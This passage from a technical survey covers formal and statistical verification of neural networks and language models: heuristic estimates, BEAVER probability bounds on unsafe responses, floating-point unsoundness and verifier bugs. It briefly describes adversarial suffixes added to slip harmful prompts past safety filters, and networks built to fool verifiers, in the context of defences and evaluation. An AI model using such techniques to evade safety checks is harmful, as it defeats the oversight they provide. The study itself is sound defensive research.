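Compact proofs become weak because they assume the worst about unexplained errors, so Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical case instead. The Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit that funded their work, has pursued this idea for several years. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as independent until someone points out a connection between them.

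In the small network, suppose x1 and x2 are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The sum x1 + x2 exceeds 1 for one eighth of the inputs, and so does the difference x1 − x2. If we treat the two as independent, we estimate that both exceed 1 for 1/64 of the inputs, or about 1.6%. But they can't both exceed 1, because they add up to 2·x1, which is at most 2. Taking this fact into account lowers the estimate to 0, a kind of correction that a valid proof never needs.

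An estimate can also be too low, which is more dangerous. A quarter of the inputs have x1 > 0.5, so the same reasoning gives an estimate of 1/32 for the share of inputs with both x1 > 0.5 and x1 + x2 > 1. The true share is 3/32.

Estimates may be possible where proofs are not. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) argues that properties of a large model can have short heuristic arguments even when they have no short proof. People wouldn't need to understand these arguments, so the method could work even for behaviour that has no simple explanation. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) presents a heuristic estimator for circuits of logical operations, designed to give estimates consistent with any proofs it receives. One hope is to estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in tests.

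The center's researchers now have results for simple networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a ReLU network with random weights without running it on any inputs. Their method works through the layers like bound propagation, but it passes on statistics instead of limits, such as each unit's average and how pairs of units vary together.

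The networks tested had 256 units per layer. With two hidden layers, the best versions had a mean squared error around 1,000 times lower than sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, their error was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

The method also did well on rare events. It estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. That many samples would usually contain no such event.

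The accuracy guarantee is an average over random weights, so it does not limit the error for any particular network. Even if an estimate of one failure in a billion inputs is correct, someone could still search for an input that causes a failure. Training also creates dependencies between weights, which an estimate that assumes independence can miss.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues leave trained networks as an open problem, and expect a solution to require a record of how training shaped the weights. They conjecture that, given such a record, an estimate based on the weights can always do at least as well as sampling. They call the conjecture bold because it implies that we could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play any games.

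## What has been proved about language models?

Every proof about a language model covers all the cases in some set. That set determines how useful the proof is and how large the model can be.

| What "for all" covers | Kind of result | Largest models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to one input | proof | small classifiers |
| Responses to one prompt, up to a length limit | proved limits on a probability | language models of up to 70 billion parameters, which anyone can download |
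| Prompts from a chosen distribution | statistical | the same language models |
| Texts up to a length limit | proof of an approximation, with errors | none |

### Small changes to one input

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, presented what they call the first verification method for transformers. Like CROWN, it puts linear bounds around every operation in the network. It then computes a lower limit on the gap between the probability of the right class and the probability of the most likely wrong one. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, knew of only one other line of work on verifying transformers. Both lines had tested their methods on sentiment classifiers, which judge whether a text is positive or negative.

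Attention is hard to enclose between linear bounds because of its query-key products and its softmax. If a query entry q and a key entry k each lie between −1 and 1, then (q + 1)·(k + 1) is never negative, which gives the linear bound

q·k ≥ −q − k − 1

At q = k = 0 this bound is −1, although the product is 0.

In the softmax, raising one score lowers the weights of all other positions, so a verifier loses precision if it treats each weight separately. Suppose three positions have the values 0, 1 and 2, and the verifier knows only that e^(score) lies between 1 and 2 at each. The weighted average of the values is then at least 0.75. Treated separately, the second and third weights are each at least 0.2, which guarantees an average of only 0.6.

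Each weight is at least 1/(1 + 2 + 2) = 0.2 and at most 2/(2 + 1 + 1) = 0.5. Using the minimum weight everywhere gives a lower bound of 0.2·1 + 0.2·2 = 0.6. But those three weights add up to 0.6, and real weights always add up to 1. Under that condition, the worst weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which raise the bound to 0.3·1 + 0.2·2 = 0.7. The second line of work that Liao and colleagues describe used a condition of this kind.

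The true minimum is 0.75. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, prove how to find it exactly. If all scores but one are fixed, the average only rises or only falls as the remaining score increases, so the worst case always has every score at one end of its interval. With K positions that leaves 2^K combinations. They then show that only K + 1 of these matter. Sort the positions by value, give the first m the highest score and the rest the lowest, and try every m from 0 to K:

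| m | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| 0 | (0 + 1 + 2) / (1 + 1 + 1) = 1 |
| 1 | (0 + 1 + 2) / (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.75 |
| 2 | (0 + 2 + 2) / (2 + 2 + 1) = 0.8 |
| 3 | (0 + 2 + 4) / (2 + 2 + 2) = 1 |

No method can prove a tighter bound from these score intervals alone. To prove one, a method would have to account for how the scores depend on each other or on the values.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi built this calculation into a CROWN-style verifier and tested it on small networks that classify handwritten digits. Each network has one attention layer and treats patches of the image as tokens. The table gives the share of correctly classified images for which the verifier proved that the answer cannot change.

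| Task | Largest change per pixel | CROWN | With the exact softmax bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits, 16 patches | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The improvement is large, but the last two rows show how quickly the proofs fail on a slightly harder task. The results were also modest for a complete transformer block, in which a layer of 64 hidden units follows the attention. Such a network classified 70.8% of clothing images correctly. For changes of up to 0.02 per pixel, CROWN certified 5.6% of all images. Using the better of CROWN's bound and the new one for each rival class raised this to 14.0%.

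The exact bound is also fast to compute. On a few small attention blocks, it took less than a tenth of a second per case, while branch and bound took 268 to 395 seconds. In one setting, it certified 62.5% of the cases, compared with 50.0% for branch and bound. It did worse than α-CROWN on one block that adds the attention layer's input to its output.

These networks process images, have one block and leave out layer normalization, a standard component of language models. Other work also seeks tighter bounds, such as *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026). Exact verification has so far required a different kind of attention. According to Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, the exact method of Liao and colleagues applies to attention that uses sparsemax instead of softmax. None of these results covers a model that writes text.

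### All responses to one prompt

If the prompt is fixed, the only uncertainty comes from the random choice of each token in the response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are still about 10^160 possible responses of 32 tokens. A claim that the model never gives a certain short answer is usually false, because softmax gives every token a probability above 0. One can hope instead to prove an upper bound on the probability of bad answers.

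Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, compute such limits. Their verifier needs a prompt, the model's next-token probabilities and a checker, which is a program that accepts or rejects a complete response. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The quantity to bound is

P = sum of the probabilities of all accepted responses

BEAVER builds a tree in which every branch is the beginning of a possible response. It repeatedly picks the most probable undecided branch. If the branch is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token and adds a branch for each token. If the branch is a complete response, BEAVER passes it to the checker.

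Suppose a toy model has only three tokens: "ok", "bad" and a marker that ends the response. The checker rejects every response that contains "bad", and BEAVER stops once every undecided branch has a probability of 0.08 or less.

| Step | Most probable undecided branch | Probability | What happens | Lower limit on P | Upper limit on P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing written yet | 1 | run model: ok 0.7, bad 0.2, end 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
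| 2 | ok | 0.7 | run model: end 0.56, ok 0.07, bad 0.07 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | ok, end | 0.56 | accepted | 0.56 | 1 |
| 4 | bad | 0.2 | run model: end 0.18, ok 0.01, bad 0.01 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 5 | bad, end | 0.18 | rejected | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| 6 | end (an empty response) | 0.1 | accepted | 0.66 | 0.82 |

The lower limit is the total probability of the accepted responses, and the upper limit is 1 minus the total probability of the rejected ones. The difference of 0.16 is the total probability of four undecided branches, each at most 0.07. P lies between 0.66 and 0.82 however those branches turn out. The limits are valid after every step, so the user can stop at any time.

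In this example, no later token can undo a "bad", so a verifier that also checked unfinished branches could reject "bad" and "ok, bad" as soon as they appear. It would get limits of 0.66 and 0.73 after two runs of the model instead of three. BEAVER does this for checkers whose rejections are final.

This is branch and bound applied to the responses rather than to the ReLUs. It avoids most obstacles to verifying large models because it never bounds a layer. Each step is an ordinary run of the model, so depth and softmax cause no loss of precision. The number of steps stays manageable because probability shrinks along every branch. Fewer than 1,000 branches of any given length can have a probability above 0.001, so responses of 32 tokens have fewer than 32,000 branches to expand. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no verifier of this kind can reach the same tolerance with fewer runs.

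### Results for five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models that anyone can download, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on 300 prompts for each of three tasks. They call a prompt safe if P is provably at least 0.9, risky if P is provably below 0.9, and open if the limits do not settle the matter. The counts for Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, were:

| Task | The checker rejects | Longest response | Risky | Safe | Open |
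|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a list of email addresses | any of 3,294 addresses from the leaked emails of the company Enron | 16 tokens | 153 | 147 | 0 |
| Completing C or C++ code | code that matches a rule for insecure patterns | 32 tokens | 103 | 54 | 143 |
| Continuing offensive text | text that a classifier scores as at least 0.5 toxic | 32 tokens | 54 | 142 | 104 |

Every prompt came with instructions written to provoke a violation, so the counts do not measure behavior in ordinary use. The models also differed by task. On offensive text, Llama-3.3-70B was risky on 279 prompts and safe on one.

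Verification took about two minutes per prompt for code and offensive text, with 32 prompts running in parallel, and 3.5 seconds for the email addresses. For comparison, the team built a verifier that draws random responses and adds up the probabilities of the different ones. This method is also sound, but drawing the same response again adds nothing to the total. On offensive text, it proved 34 prompts risky for Llama-3.3-70B and left 266 open, while BEAVER left 20 open.

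A "safe" verdict is weaker than it sounds, since up to one response in ten may still be unacceptable. Stronger verdicts would be expensive. For Qwen3-4B on code, Wadhwa and colleagues lowered the tolerance in two steps:

| Tolerance | Runs of the model per prompt | Average gap between the limits | Risky | Safe | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 0.39 | 100 | 24 | 176 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 0.25 | 104 | 53 | 143 |
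| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 0.15 | 108 | 93 | 99 |

Most of the open prompts that the extra work settled were safe. But each step took more than five times as many runs and reduced the gap by less than half. At this rate, proving that bad responses are rarer than one in a million is impractical for prompts like these.

Safety can also be harder to prove than risk because a model can word a refusal in many ways. If each wording has a tiny probability, BEAVER never reaches most of them. In one experiment, a reasoning model decided to refuse in 301 cases. BEAVER could prove only one of the resulting answers safe, certified nine as risky and left the rest undecided.

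That experiment used models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning is too long for the tree, so the team sampled it and applied BEAVER only to the answer that follows. On code, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking drafted a program that passed the checker in 164 cases, but its final answer was still risky in 80 of them. In the cases the team inspected, the draft stopped before the line where the insecure code would go, so the result does not show that the model switched from secure to insecure code.

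The guarantee also applies only to the given weights and prompt, to responses up to the length limit, and to sampling at temperature 1, where the model's probabilities are used unchanged. It depends on the checker too, which accepts an insecure program if it matches none of the rules. Because BEAVER needs the probabilities of the possible next tokens, outsiders cannot run it on a model they can reach only through a company's interface. The company could run it on a frontier model, although long answers would still be a problem.

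### Very rare responses

For some responses, even a one-in-a-million probability is too high. BEAVER may leave such rare responses undecided because it explores the most probable branches first. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search for them directly and prove a lower bound on the probability of harmful responses.

Their method also builds a tree of responses, but it favours branches that look likely to turn harmful. To recognise these, it averages the model's internal values over 64 harmful responses and subtracts the average over 64 harmless ones, which gives a direction. A branch gets a high score if the model's internal values on that branch point in this direction and the branch's probability is not too small. When a branch becomes harmful, the method adds its probability to the total and stops extending it.

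The total cannot exceed the true probability of a harmful response, because it includes only harmful branches and counts none of them twice. As with compact proofs, a wrong guess about how the model works weakens the result but does not make it false.

The team tried this on prompts that ask for the ingredients of an explosive. They counted a response as harmful if it named one of three chemicals. Both methods in the table could generate 1,000 tokens per setting.

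| Model | Temperature | Range from random sampling (95% confidence) | Proved minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.2 | 0 to 0.264 | 0 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 0 to 0.264 | 2.27 × 10^−14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.2 | 0 to 0.038 | 3.76 × 10^−19 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.0 | 0 to 0.052 | 4.25 × 10^−7 |

Sampling found no harmful response in any of these settings, but 1,000 tokens yield few complete responses. An upper limit of 0.264 corresponds to only about 12. The proved minimum for Llama 3.2 3B at temperature 1 is about one harmful response in 2.4 million, which matters for a model with many users. The minimum for Phi-4 is too low to have much practical meaning, and the true probability could be far higher.

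The search also returns the responses it found, which developers can use for further training. But it cannot show that a model is safe, because it gives no upper limit on the probability of harm.

Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with the method of Nazeri and colleagues on 50 prompts per task, allowing both methods the same number of runs per prompt. For Qwen3-4B on code, BEAVER proved 19 prompts risky and 10 safe, while the other method proved 12 risky and none safe. For Gemma-3-12B on offensive text, BEAVER proved 47 prompts risky and the other method proved 20. Wadhwa and colleagues used their own version of the other method. The test also suits BEAVER, because a prompt counts as risky only if more than 10% of responses are unacceptable, and the best way to prove that is to find the most probable responses. The results are weak evidence about which method is better at finding failures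 with a probability of one in a million.

### From one prompt to many

Verifying a random sample of prompts lets us draw conclusions about the distribution they come from. For the code task, Wadhwa and colleagues combined each of 32 requests with 128 provocative instructions, which gave 4,096 prompts, and drew 300 of them at random. They proved that 103 of these were risky for Qwen3-4B, so with 95% confidence, at least 29% of the 4,096 prompts are risky for that model. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figure is at least 46%.

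Each verdict on a single prompt is a proof, but the step from 300 prompts to all 4,096 is a statistical inference. At the reported average speed, verifying all 4,096 would take only five to six hours and would replace that inference with a proof. Sampling becomes necessary for larger distributions, where it can miss inputs that a deliberate attacker would find.

A proof about a filter around the model can cover all attacks of a certain form. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi mention a method called erase-and-check. Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful prompt to get it past a safety filter. The method runs the filter on the full text and on the versions with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on up to 20. One of these versions is the original harmful prompt, so if the filter catches that prompt on its own, the method catches it with any such addition.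 This covers about 10^100 possible additions with 21 runs of the filter, but the proof doesn't cover the language model behind the filter, or harmful prompts that the filter misses even without an addition.

### A whole model as an automaton

A more ambitious approach uses a weighted automaton as the simplified model. Such an automaton has a fixed number of states and stores one number for each. When it reads a token, it multiplies this list of numbers by a fixed matrix for that token, and its output is a weighted sum of the list at the end of the text. Two states are enough to count how often the token "a" occurs, because one number can stay at 1 while the other rises by 1 at each "a". Standard algorithms can determine, for example, whether two weighted automata give the same output for every text, regardless of length.

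Agarwal and colleagues propose a way to turn a transformer with one attention layer into a weighted automaton. First they rewrite attention as a calculation that reads the text one token at a time. Let q be the query at the last position, and let w_i = e^(q·k_i) be the weight of position i before normalisation, where k_i is its key. With v_i for the value at position i and W_i for the running total w_1 + … + w_i, the update is

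f_i = (w_i / W_i)·v_i + (W_{i−1} / W_i)·f_{i−1}

The printed proof mistakenly treats f_i here as the sum of the weighted values and divides by W_n at the end to get an average, but the update already produces the average. Removing this division corrects the formula. For example, with weights 1 and 3 and values 10 and 20, attention returns (10 + 60)/4 = 17.5. Starting from f_1 = 10, the update also gives f_2 = (3/4)·20 + (1/4)·10 = 17.5, which the final division would turn into 4.375.

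The second problem is harder to fix. All the weights depend on q, which belongs to the last token, so the calculation needs the last token before it can process the first. If another token follows, q changes, and so does every earlier weight. But a recurrent network, as Agarwal and colleagues define it, starts from fixed values and updates them using only the token it has just reached.

The model analysed has one layer and no information about positions, so the query depends only on the last token. One could therefore keep a separate running average for every token in the vocabulary, which means 100,000 averages for 100,000 tokens, and then use the one that matches the last token. In a deeper transformer the query depends on the whole text, so this repair fails too.

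The next step does not actually need the recurrence, since it uses only the outputs for complete texts, and the transformer can supply those. It arranges them in a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. For the automaton that counts "a", part of the table is:

| Beginning | Ending: empty | Ending: a | Ending: aa |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 1 | 2 |
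| a | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| aa | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Each row equals the one above plus 1, so every row is a combination of two patterns, (0, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 1). The number of independent patterns in the full table, its rank, is the smallest number of states an automaton for this function can have.

Often no automaton can reproduce attention exactly. For example, suppose all scores are equal and attention returns the share of tokens that are "a". A text with one "a" followed only by "b"s then gives 1 divided by its length. In the table, the rows for such texts begin 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and none of them is a combination of the others, however many rows and columns are included. Agarwal and colleagues therefore keep only the strongest patterns and bound the resulting error by a multiple of what they left out.

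The table's size rules the method out for real models.

| Vocabulary | Longest beginning or ending | Rows | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 15 | 225 |
| 100,000 tokens | 1 token | 100,001 | about 10^10 |
| 100,000 tokens | 2 tokens | about 10^10 | about 10^20 |
| 100,000 tokens | 3 tokens | about 10^15 | about 10^30 |

At four bytes per entry, the third table would take up 400 million terabytes, and the method needs another table of the same size for every token in the vocabulary. The guarantee would cover only texts of up to two tokens, but filling the table requires running the model on every text of up to four tokens, which would already test every text the guarantee covers.

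Agarwal and colleagues report that the exponential growth kept them from trying the method on real transformers. They suggest sampling parts of the table instead, which could make the method feasible but would require a new argument for the entries left out.

They also propose a statistical test of whether a model's responses follow nearly the same distribution as a given automaton. The test needs only samples, so it could in principle be used on a model available only through a company's interface. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and texts of up to two tokens, the formula gives a sample size in the hundreds of millions. The stated guarantee is also too strong. Under it, the test must accept every model whose distance from the automaton is below a limit and reject every model above it, but no fixed number of samples can separate a model just below the limit from one just above.

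## Does a proof hold for the software that actually runs?

A proof about a neural network does not automatically hold for the software that runs it. The proofs described so far treat a network as a function over the real numbers, computed exactly. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after almost every operation, so the program computes a slightly different function. A reported proof can also be wrong because the verifier has a bug, or useless because the verifier analysed a different version of the network from the one in use.

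### Rounding and the order of addition

The small network, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), provably never exceeds 2 for inputs between −1 and 1. Suppose it runs on a computer that keeps three significant digits and rounds halves up. At the input (1, 0.125), the first sum is 1.125, which becomes 1.13, and the second is exactly 0.875. They add up to 2.005, which becomes 2.01, so the program exceeds the limit even though the proof is correct. The weaker claim that y is at most 2.5 still holds, because its margin is much larger than the rounding error.

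Real computers keep more digits, about 16 in the 64-bit format and 7 in the 32-bit format, but they have the same problem. The order of additions can also change the result. In 64-bit arithmetic,

(2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0

(2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 1

Just above 2^53, or about 9 quadrillion, the 64-bit floating-point format can store only even numbers, so 2^53 + 1 rounds to 2^53. The same happens at 2^24, or about 16.8 million, in the 32-bit format, and at 256 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models.

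A unit in a large network adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and a graphics processor splits such a sum among many small processors. The order of the additions depends on the hardware, the software library and the batch size (the number of inputs processed together), and it can change from one run to the next. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) therefore distinguishes theoretical soundness, where a verifier's proofs hold for the real-number network, from practical soundness, where they hold for every output that the deployed program can produce.

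### Verified networks that failed when run

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They trained one network to read handwritten digits and another to classify small colour images. For each network, they took 32 images on which MIPVerify had proved it robust. They darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness, then searched for a nearby image that the running network would classify differently.

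They ran each network with five standard implementations of the same calculation and found such an image in 82 of the 320 cases, 16 with digits and 66 with colour images. The fastest implementation, which also has the largest rounding errors, failed in 32 of its 64 cases.

These networks were not sabotaged, but the images were deliberately borderline. In every successful case, the right class led by at most 0.00032 at the start of the final search, so the result is weak evidence about images where the right class has a comfortable lead. CROWN could not prove robustness for any of the darkened digits, although it could for 29 of the 32 originals. Its looser bounds happened to provide a safety margin. This protection disappears if an attacker can also choose the network. Jia and Rinard built one for which CROWN's guarantee was false on all five implementations.

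Zombori and colleagues (2021) also used a specially built network, but exploited rounding in the verifier's own solver. In tests by Szász and colleagues, that network fooled verifiers that rely on such a solver but not those that use bound propagation throughout.

Szász and colleagues then showed that bound propagation can fail too. Suppose a verifier encloses the sum above by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. It gets a range of 0 to 2 if it adds in the first order, and exactly 1 if it adds in the second. Both ranges contain the true sum, but the second leaves out the 0 that a program adding in the first order returns.

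To test this, they altered a digit-reading network so that its behaviour depended on the number format or the order of additions. In some environments it read 98.11% of the test digits correctly, and in others 0.11%. For one version, changing the batch size from 10 to 1 on the same graphics processor caused the drop. They gave the altered networks to eight verifiers in ten configurations. A practically sound verifier should certify none of the images, because the network misreads each one in some environment.

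| What triggers the failure | Environments where the network failed | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 1 of 2 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

Whether the last row counts as a real failure depends on which orders one considers possible. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should cover all of them, because it is very hard to list the orders a complex system might use. The first row is harder to dismiss, because developers often run a network in a different format from the one the verifier used.

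An attacker would have to supply the network to exploit this, which is plausible when companies download models that others have trained. If nobody has tampered with the network, the danger is mostly limited to properties that hold by a tiny margin.

### Quantized controllers

Quantization changes a network much more than ordinary rounding does. Manino describes the problem for controllers, where the usual theory assumes that values vary continuously. Suppose a controller should move a machine from position x towards 0 by applying a correction of −x/2, but can output only whole numbers. At x = 0.8 the correction is −0.4, which rounds to 0, so the machine stays where it is. Engineers call the range of positions where this happens a dead zone.

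A standard way to prove stability is to find a function, called a Lyapunov certificate, that keeps decreasing until the machine reaches its target. With a quantized controller, the function may stop decreasing inside the dead zone. Manino's version therefore excludes a small region around the target, so its guarantee is weaker but holds for the controller in use.

### Bugs in verifiers

Most benchmark problems have no known answer, so if one tool reports a proof and nobody finds a counterexample, it is hard to tell whether the proof is right. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every property in the vision transformer benchmark, but the results later turned out to be unsound. This is a reason to be cautious about the proofs that only one tool found on the same benchmark in 2026.

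Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built problems with known answers by training 26 small networks to give a wrong answer at chosen points and right answers everywhere else that an attack might search. They kept the 206 counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find. They also added ordinary problems so that developers could not assume that every property was false.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported false proofs for up to 10 of the 206 properties, depending on how they split the problem into cases. The 2023 version of Marabou did so for 29. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no such errors, though neither could handle the vision transformers.

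The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from auto_LiRPA, a library that the two verifiers use to compute bounds. Average pooling replaces each small window of an image with its average, and auto_LiRPA assumed that every window starts where the previous one ends. When windows were spaced differently, it returned wrong bounds without warning, a bug its developers have since fixed. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence that a result is correct if they share code. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, but its developers suspect the connection to an outside solver.

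A tool that passes this test may still have bugs, since most of the tools' answers were "unknown", which can't be wrong.

### Wrong answers in the competition

The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one, so guessing gains points on average only if a tool is right more than 93.75% of the time. This discourages careless claims, but a tool that is wrong 5% of the time would still gain points.

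Rounding also makes it hard to decide which answers are wrong. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the results twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. The table gives the number of main-track answers that the organisers counted as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample.

| Tool | 2025, exact | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
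|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| Agate | did not enter | did not enter | 955 |

The years are not directly comparable, because the problems and rules changed. The figures also do not show how many false proofs there were, since a missing counterexample counts too. Agate is an early prototype.

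Ladner and colleagues explain how a tolerance can cause a correct proof to be judged wrong. For example, the small network's output is always below 2.00005, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, the input (1, 0), where y is 2, would count as a counterexample to that claim. Some of the answers in the middle column may therefore have been correct proofs of the exact property. Under the 2026 rules, such a near miss still earns full points, but it cannot overturn another tool's proof. The input itself must satisfy the specification exactly.

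### Bounds that allow for rounding

The most direct remedy is to compute bounds that include the rounding errors of the deployed program. Verifiers can do this by rounding each lower limit down and each upper limit up, and some already do. According to Szász and colleagues, bound propagation is practically sound if it follows the program's exact order of operations and uses the same number format and rounding rules. The program must then always add in the same order, which rules out many fast implementations. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the worst order, a problem that Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard.

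Such a proof also applies only to one implementation. Jia and Rinard point out that a faster convolution algorithm or a shorter number format can invalidate it, and recommend that verifiers state which implementations their results cover. They reject the simpler idea of proving robustness for a distance of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because nobody has proved that this margin is large enough and an attacker who controls the network can magnify the rounding errors.

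Exact arithmetic would eliminate rounding errors, but both the verifier and the deployed network would have to use it. Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that offered it, and they expected exact solvers to be too slow.

Quantization can help here, even though it causes problems for controllers. If all weights and values are whole numbers, sums are exact in any order as long as they do not grow too large to store. The verifier and the program can then compute the same results. However, the proof has to be about the quantized network rather than the original.

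One can also verify the program's code instead of a mathematical description of the network. Manino cites *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) as an example. This approach covers the operations the program actually performs, including rounding, but takes much more computation. In 2020, Jia and Rinard noted that solvers could in principle model floating-point arithmetic exactly, but that those used for neural networks all approximated it for speed.

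### Proofs that another program can check

Verifiers are too complex to prove free of bugs, so some write out a proof that a much simpler program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works for verifiers that split a problem into cases.

Suppose the claim is that the small network's output never exceeds 2.5. In the case where both ReLUs are active, a counterexample would have to satisfy

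y = 2·x1, x1 ≤ 1 and y > 2.5

Multiplying the second condition by 2 gives 2·x1 ≤ 2, so y is at most 2, which contradicts the third condition. The verifier needs to record only the multipliers. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions like these has no solution.

The full proof is a tree with one branch for each case. The checker confirms that the branches cover every possibility and that the multipliers at the end of each branch lead to a contradiction. It also checks the lemmas the verifier used, such as "if this ReLU's output is at most 5, its input is at most 5". The checker doesn't have to search for a proof, so its code can be short.

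*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes storing the multipliers as fractions and checking them with exact arithmetic. A rounding error in the solver could then make a correct result fail the check, but it could not make a false one pass.

The main drawback of producing proofs is their size, because a verifier may go through a huge number of cases and record many lemmas in each. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* adds that proof production uses much more memory and requires the verifier to switch off some optimisations.

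Isac and colleagues make proofs smaller by removing lemmas they don't need. Whenever the verifier closes a case, their method traces back from the final contradiction to the lemmas used to derive it, then to the lemmas those used, and so on. It then looks for dependencies it can drop, which makes more lemmas unnecessary. Depending on the benchmark, their best version made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%. It added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

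The competition does not yet require such proofs, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Checking a proof does not show that the program behaves like the real-number network. The conditions above describe exact arithmetic, so the three-digit computer would still return 2.01 at (1, 0.125), even if a perfect checker had accepted a proof that y never exceeds 2.

### Networks in proof assistants

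A proof assistant is a program in which people write mathematical proofs and a small, trusted core checks every step. A proof assistant can combine a proof about a network with one about the machine it controls. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) does this with a tool called Vehicle, which passes the network's part of the problem to ordinary verifiers. The proof assistant does not check their answers, so the combined proof is only as reliable as Vehicle and the verifiers. The paper suggests adding checkable proofs to solve this problem.

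*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines the network inside a proof assistant called Lean. Developers normally write a network in one program, export it to another format and verify the exported copy. Each step can change what the network computes, for example by treating the edges of an image differently or by leaving out part of the data preparation. If a verifier assumes that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the deployed program supplies values from 0 to 255, the proof covers different inputs from the ones the network receives.

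TorchLean uses a single definition of the network to run, train and verify it. Users can interpret this definition with exact real numbers, 32-bit arithmetic or intervals, so they can state precisely which version a proof covers. Outside verifiers, such as the CROWN family, can do the hard search, and Lean checks the certificates they produce.

This does not make frontier models easier to verify, since someone still has to find the proof. George and colleagues also leave the fast routines for graphics processors unverified and mark them as outside the proof. Anyone who runs a network on such hardware still has to trust that these routines match the definition.

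## What does a verified region guarantee about alignment?

To judge what a proof contributes to alignment, call a system aligned if it acts as the people responsible for it intend in every situation it meets. Getting from a proof to alignment takes an argument with four premises, where X is the verified region and P the condition proved there:

1. For every input in X, the network's output satisfies P.
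2. Every input the network receives lies in X.
3. An output that satisfies P is one that people intend.
4. The rest of the system carries out the outputs without breaking P.

If all four are true, the system acts as intended. Verification establishes the first, provided that rounding errors don't invalidate the proof and that any result proved on a simplified model also holds for the actual network. The other three need separate evidence.

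### Coverage

A typical robustness proof for a small colour image covers changes of up to 1/255 to each of its 3,072 numbers. Each number can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the proof covers a range of 2/255, so the verified box makes up this share of all possible inputs:

(2/255)^3,072 ≈ 10^−6468

Proofs for a million images would raise the share to at most 10^−6462.

The proofs can still be useful despite these figures, because the share of the input space a proof covers can differ greatly from the share of real inputs it covers. Nearly all of that space consists of random-looking noise that no camera will ever record. Suppose x2 is always 0 when the small network, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), is in use. All the real inputs then lie on a line, which has no area, so a proof about the line covers 0% of the square of possible inputs but 100% of the inputs that occur. A proof about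 everything except a thin strip around the line would cover nearly all of the square but none of the inputs that occur.

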